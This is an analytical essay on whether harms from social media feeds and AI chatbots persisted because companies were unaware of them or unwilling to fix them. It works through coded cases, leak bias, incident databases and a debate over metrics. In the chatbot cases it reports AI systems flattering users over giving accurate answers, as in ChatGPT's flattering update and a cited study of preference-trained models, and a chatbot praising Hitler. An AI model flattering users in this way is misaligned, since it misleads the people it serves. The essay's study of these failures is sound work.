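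The dates for Facebook's divisive feed are better. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, months after the new formula was introduced, and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. A data scientist proposed limiting reshares in April 2019, and Facebook began wider tests of a similar change in August 2021. If Facebook had a usable fix from the first proposal, it was unwilling for 28 months. If it had one only from spring 2020, it was unwilling for about 16 months, slightly less time than it had spent looking for a fix. Unwillingness is still the better answer, because Facebook was only running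 more tests in August 2021.

| | Feeds | Chatbots | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First failure** | | | |
| Awareness | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Willingness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Longest failure** | | | |
| Awareness | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Willingness | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Ability | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Awareness fails first far more often than the other conditions, but that result was almost inevitable because a company rarely knows about a harm on the first day. Which condition failed longest is more informative. Awareness and willingness tie on that measure, but the durations differ greatly. In the five chatbot failures where unawareness lasted longest, it totaled less than a year. Instagram's refusal to make existing teenagers' accounts private lasted about six years by itself, minus the time Meta spent studying the change.

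Part of the difference between feeds and chatbots comes from their ages, since a three-year-old product can't have a six-year failure. Several of the chatbot harms also began with a recent release, so the company could withdraw that release, whereas visible like counts had been part of Instagram since its 2010 launch.

The count omits compulsive use of TikTok, Meta's scam advertisements and children under 13 on Instagram because the public record doesn't show when the harm started or when managers learned of it. All three cases look more like failures of willingness or intent than of awareness, so omitting them makes the companies look better.

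### Coding the disputed cases the other way

A harsh critic could change seven of the answers about which condition failed longest. For the April version of ChatGPT, the critic would argue that OpenAI had no test for flattery because it hadn't wanted to spend the time on one. OpenAI conceded that its research on emotional reliance had not become part of its launch process, and that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained on human preferences often favoured well-written flattery over a more accurate answer, so OpenAI could have guessed that rewarding thumbs-up ratings would encourage flattery.

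OpenAI's managers may not have known how bad things were. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises the New York Times investigation as finding that managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, but it also quotes the newspaper's conclusion that OpenAI "did not see the scale" of the disturbing conversations. The managers may have overruled the team without understanding its concerns.

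The harsh critic would also treat the unread self-harm flags as a refusal to look, and count all five unknowns as failures of willingness. Some evidence suggests deliberate blindness at YouTube. According to one former executive, lawyers told employees who didn't work in moderation to avoid searching for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken YouTube's legal position. Nobody put this advice in writing. In early 2018 an employee went looking anyway, grouped the "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category, and found that its engagement matched that of music, sports and gaming. The Daily Herald adds that a person familiar with the executive team didn't recall seeing the experiment. YouTube denied putting engagement above everything else and pointed to more than 30 policy changes in 2018.

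A lenient reader would make the opposite choices. They would accept Musk's technical explanation, which would remove his case from the count, and treat the rules for Meta's chatbots as a mistake that no one senior had noticed. They would assume that Facebook, OpenAI and xAI were still looking for a fix during most of the months now counted as unwillingness or unknown. They would also assume that Instagram studied private accounts for long enough that its years of ignorance exceeded its years of refusal. They would count the remaining unknowns as failures of awareness.

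| Longest failure | As coded | Harsh reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Willingness | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Ability | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Intent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 5 | 0 | 0 |

On the harsh reading, willingness fails longest for six of the eight feeds and six of the nine chatbots. On the lenient reading, awareness fails longest for four of the seven remaining feeds and seven of the nine chatbots. Both readings are implausible, since every dispute would have to go the same way, but they show that the tie between awareness and willingness for longest failure depends heavily on how the disputes are resolved. Awareness is the most common first failure on both readings. It fails first in 12 of 17 cases on the harsh reading, which also counts YouTube's legal advice against the company from the start, and in all 16 cases on the lenient one.

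Excluding the allegations leaves six cases. Awareness failed first in all six and for the longest time in four. This is weak evidence, because companies admit ignorance more readily than unwillingness. None of the 17 answers rests on a finding, because no court or regulator has established precisely enough when a company learned what it knew.

### Why leaks make companies look unwilling

If a company never measured a harm, it has no internal study to leak, no email asking for a fix and no reply refusing one. Leaked papers therefore come mainly from cases where the company had already passed the first stages of awareness, and these are the cases where a lack of willingness can show.

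The effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose feeds and chatbots cause 100 harms, and that awareness fails first in 60 of them, willingness in 30 and intent in 10. Insiders eventually document 10% of the awareness cases but half of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

| First failure | Actual harms | Chance of inside documents | Documented harms | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
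| Awareness | 60 | 10% | 6 | 23% |
| Willingness | 30 | 50% | 15 | 58% |
| Intent | 10 | 50% | 5 | 19% |

Someone who read every leaked document and judged each one correctly would conclude that willingness fails first most often, even though it does so in fewer than a third of cases. Reading more leaks of the same kind wouldn't correct this error. Awareness would match willingness in the leaked count only if insiders documented 25% of the awareness cases (60 × 0.25 = 15).

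The 17 coded cases fit this pattern. Awareness was the longest failure in none of the nine cases that became public mainly through leaks, insiders or lawsuit documents. It was the longest failure in five of the other eight, which outsiders could see for themselves or learned of from users and their families. However, seven of the first nine cases are feeds and seven of the other eight are chatbots, so product type could explain the difference just as well.

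The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how a single leak can change which condition appears to have failed. It isn't in the table because it involved one decision rather than a harm that continued for months. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that leaders overruled employees who wanted to call the police, as British Columbia also alleges. But Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a dozen employees debated the question and decided against calling, which would mean the decision was made lower in the company. If no insider had talked, outsiders might have known only that OpenAI banned an account for breaking its rules, and would probably have guessed that nobody understood the danger.

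Two biases work in the other direction. A company that avoids studying a harm it suspects leaves almost the same record as a company that never thought of it, so some unwillingness gets counted as ignorance. Companies also favour ignorance as an explanation in their post-mortems, as the six admissions suggest. Nobody knows whether these two biases are larger or smaller than the bias from leaks.

The table includes only harms that someone eventually noticed, and no source can correct for those that nobody has noticed. The longest failures of awareness may still be going on, and they would not appear in any leak, lawsuit or post-mortem.

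### Sources that don't need a leak

Outside researchers can measure a harm even when the company hasn't. Experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 election give some independent support to the leaked memos about reshares. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, removing reshared posts cut the share of political content in people's feeds by nearly 20% and substantially reduced what they saw from untrustworthy sources. So Facebook's staff were probably right that reshares spread unreliable content, though the same experiments found little effect on political attitudes.

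Outsiders could have done some of the leaked research by opening new accounts. Gizmodo describes a Facebook study, cited in one of Haugen's complaints to the US financial regulator, of new users who followed well-known conservative pages such as Fox News. Within two days, Facebook was recommending conspiracy material to them. Outside audits can find harms that leaks miss, but they can't sort those harms by cause because they don't show what the company knew.

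Company post-mortems do describe causes, but selectively. YouTube reported a 70% fall in viewing of borderline videos from recommendations and specified the four weeks it had measured. But its account begins with the fix and doesn't mention that an engineer had proposed it years earlier and YouTube had refused. The Washington Post noted that YouTube also withheld the underlying figures, such as how much time people still spent on these videos.

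The AI Incident Database looks like the best alternative, because it collects reports of harm from the public and from experts, and researchers have coded the incidents by intent. As of July 2026, they had coded 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. By that coding, 42% of incidents were intentional, compared with one of the 17 cases coded above.

The two figures measure different things. The database codes an incident as intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal, and the goal can be anyone's. If a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the incident is intentional even if the company that built the voice software never meant it to be used that way. Malicious use is the largest category of risk in the database, with 283 incidents. If all of those were coded intentional, that leaves 133 intentional incidents among the other 705, or 19%. Some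 of those 133 will also involve users rather than developers. The "unintentional" group, meanwhile, combines companies that didn't know about a harm with companies that knew but weren't willing to stop it, and that is the distinction that matters most here.

Trends in the database are also hard to interpret. Globaïa, which publishes its own timeline of incidents, cites Stanford's AI Index for fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share involving fraud and scams also rose, so cheap tools for criminals are a more likely explanation than worse motives at technology companies. The repository includes a warning that reporting is voluntary and the patterns are only indicative.

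A language model codes the incidents, and researchers have barely begun to check its accuracy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with the agreed answers of two people who had classified 10 incidents. On questions of cause, every model matched those answers more closely than the two people had matched each other. This is encouraging, but 10 incidents give only 10 judgments about intent, so one different answer would change the agreement on intent by ten percentage points.

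The database isn't independent of leaks either. It includes The Wall Street Journal's report on Facebook's ranking change, which relied on Haugen's documents. The database is also better suited to sudden events than slow ones. A chatbot praising Hitler is an obvious incident, but the harm is hard to date when a feed makes teenagers lose a little sleep every night.

### Missing measures or bad incentives

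People were arguing about whether companies lack knowledge or motivation before most of these cases became public. Vendrov and Nixon started one such debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Feeds optimise for numbers that are easy to measure and improve, such as clicks and time spent, and these are only weakly correlated with what users care about.
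2. If companies could easily make money by serving users better, they would already be doing it.
3. The obstacle is therefore probably that the research is too difficult and risky for any one company to fund.
4. Once someone shows that a better system is practical and profitable, companies will adopt it quickly.
5. So outside researchers can bring the change forward.

For the fourth premise, Vendrov and Nixon cited AlexNet, an image-recognition breakthrough that Google neither invented nor funded but quickly followed with huge investments. They guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring better recommender systems about three years sooner. They also estimated a chance of about 30% that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

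A commenter called William S, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, disputed the third premise. He pointed out that some improvements needed no research. Facebook could already train software to recognise inflammatory political news and let users switch that news off. Perhaps it didn't because a company that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay on its site. If so, he thought starting a company that used existing knowledge might be more useful than producing more of it.

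Vendrov replied that hardly anyone would use such a switch, so it wouldn't change any number Facebook tracked and no engineer would have a reason to build it. He predicted that most companies would optimise for a robust, well-validated measure of users' interests if they had one, even if they lost some short-term growth. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations similarly complained that without a measurement he couldn't tell whether his system was getting closer to what users wanted.

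Vendrov's prediction holds up fairly well for chatbots. In four of the five cases where awareness was the longest failure, the company acted within days of learning about the harm. After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which suggests that it took the promise seriously, although that model's faults would also have annoyed paying customers.

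The feeds are harder for him to explain because the companies running them already had some form of measurement. Partnership on AI reports that Facebook built "well-being" metrics into its feed in 2017 and that YouTube began using measures of satisfaction and social responsibility around 2015. (A YouTube spokeswoman dated the social responsibility measure to late 2016.) YouTube still kept recommending borderline videos until 2019.

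Vendrov's prediction was about well-validated measures, though, and these may not have been well validated. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how platforms put a value into practice: they name the outcome they want, turn it into a metric, and adjust the system to raise the metric. The paper rightly treats the first two steps as separate. In 2018 Facebook named meaningful interaction as the outcome, then measured it mostly by counting comments, reactions and reshares. Tests that August suggested the change had slowed a worrying fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Meanwhile, users kept saying in the company's surveys that their feeds were worse.

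Two of Facebook's experiments in 2020 test the prediction better. The model that recognised posts users considered "bad for the world" was built on users' judgments, and it worked, but Facebook chose the weaker version that didn't reduce sessions. Facebook also secretly scored news publishers for quality, though the score normally had little weight. Roose and colleagues reported that Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight after the November election, when false claims of fraud were spreading. CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and highly partisan pages became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

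Facebook may have had a decent reason to go back, since a company that secretly grades newspapers can expect a political fight. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, also denied that it had ever put engagement before safety (quoted in Fortune, 2021). But a missing measure was not why Facebook went no further in either experiment.

William S's explanation doesn't fully fit chatbots. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, yet according to OpenAI's employees, the flattering version did well in testing partly because people came back to it more often. A subscription business also wants its customers to return, so the incentive to please users at their own expense isn't limited to advertising, and a new company that sold subscriptions wouldn't necessarily escape it.

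The two sides also agree on more than their argument suggests. Vendrov and Nixon's essay lists media pressure and regulation among the ways to make companies adopt better metrics, which would be unnecessary if a good metric were always enough. Six years later, researchers were still working out what to measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends the preferences people express through controls and settings as the most robust guide to what they value in the long run. But the Netflix engineer had warned that few people use such controls, and only 0.72% of Instagram's users turned on the setting that hid likes. A measure built on settings could therefore represent a small and unusually careful minority.

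The hidden like counts come closest to a direct test of Vendrov's prediction, because Instagram had measured a benefit to users and still didn't launch the change for everyone. Vendrov could fairly reply that one question on a five-point scale is far from a well-validated measure of users' interests.
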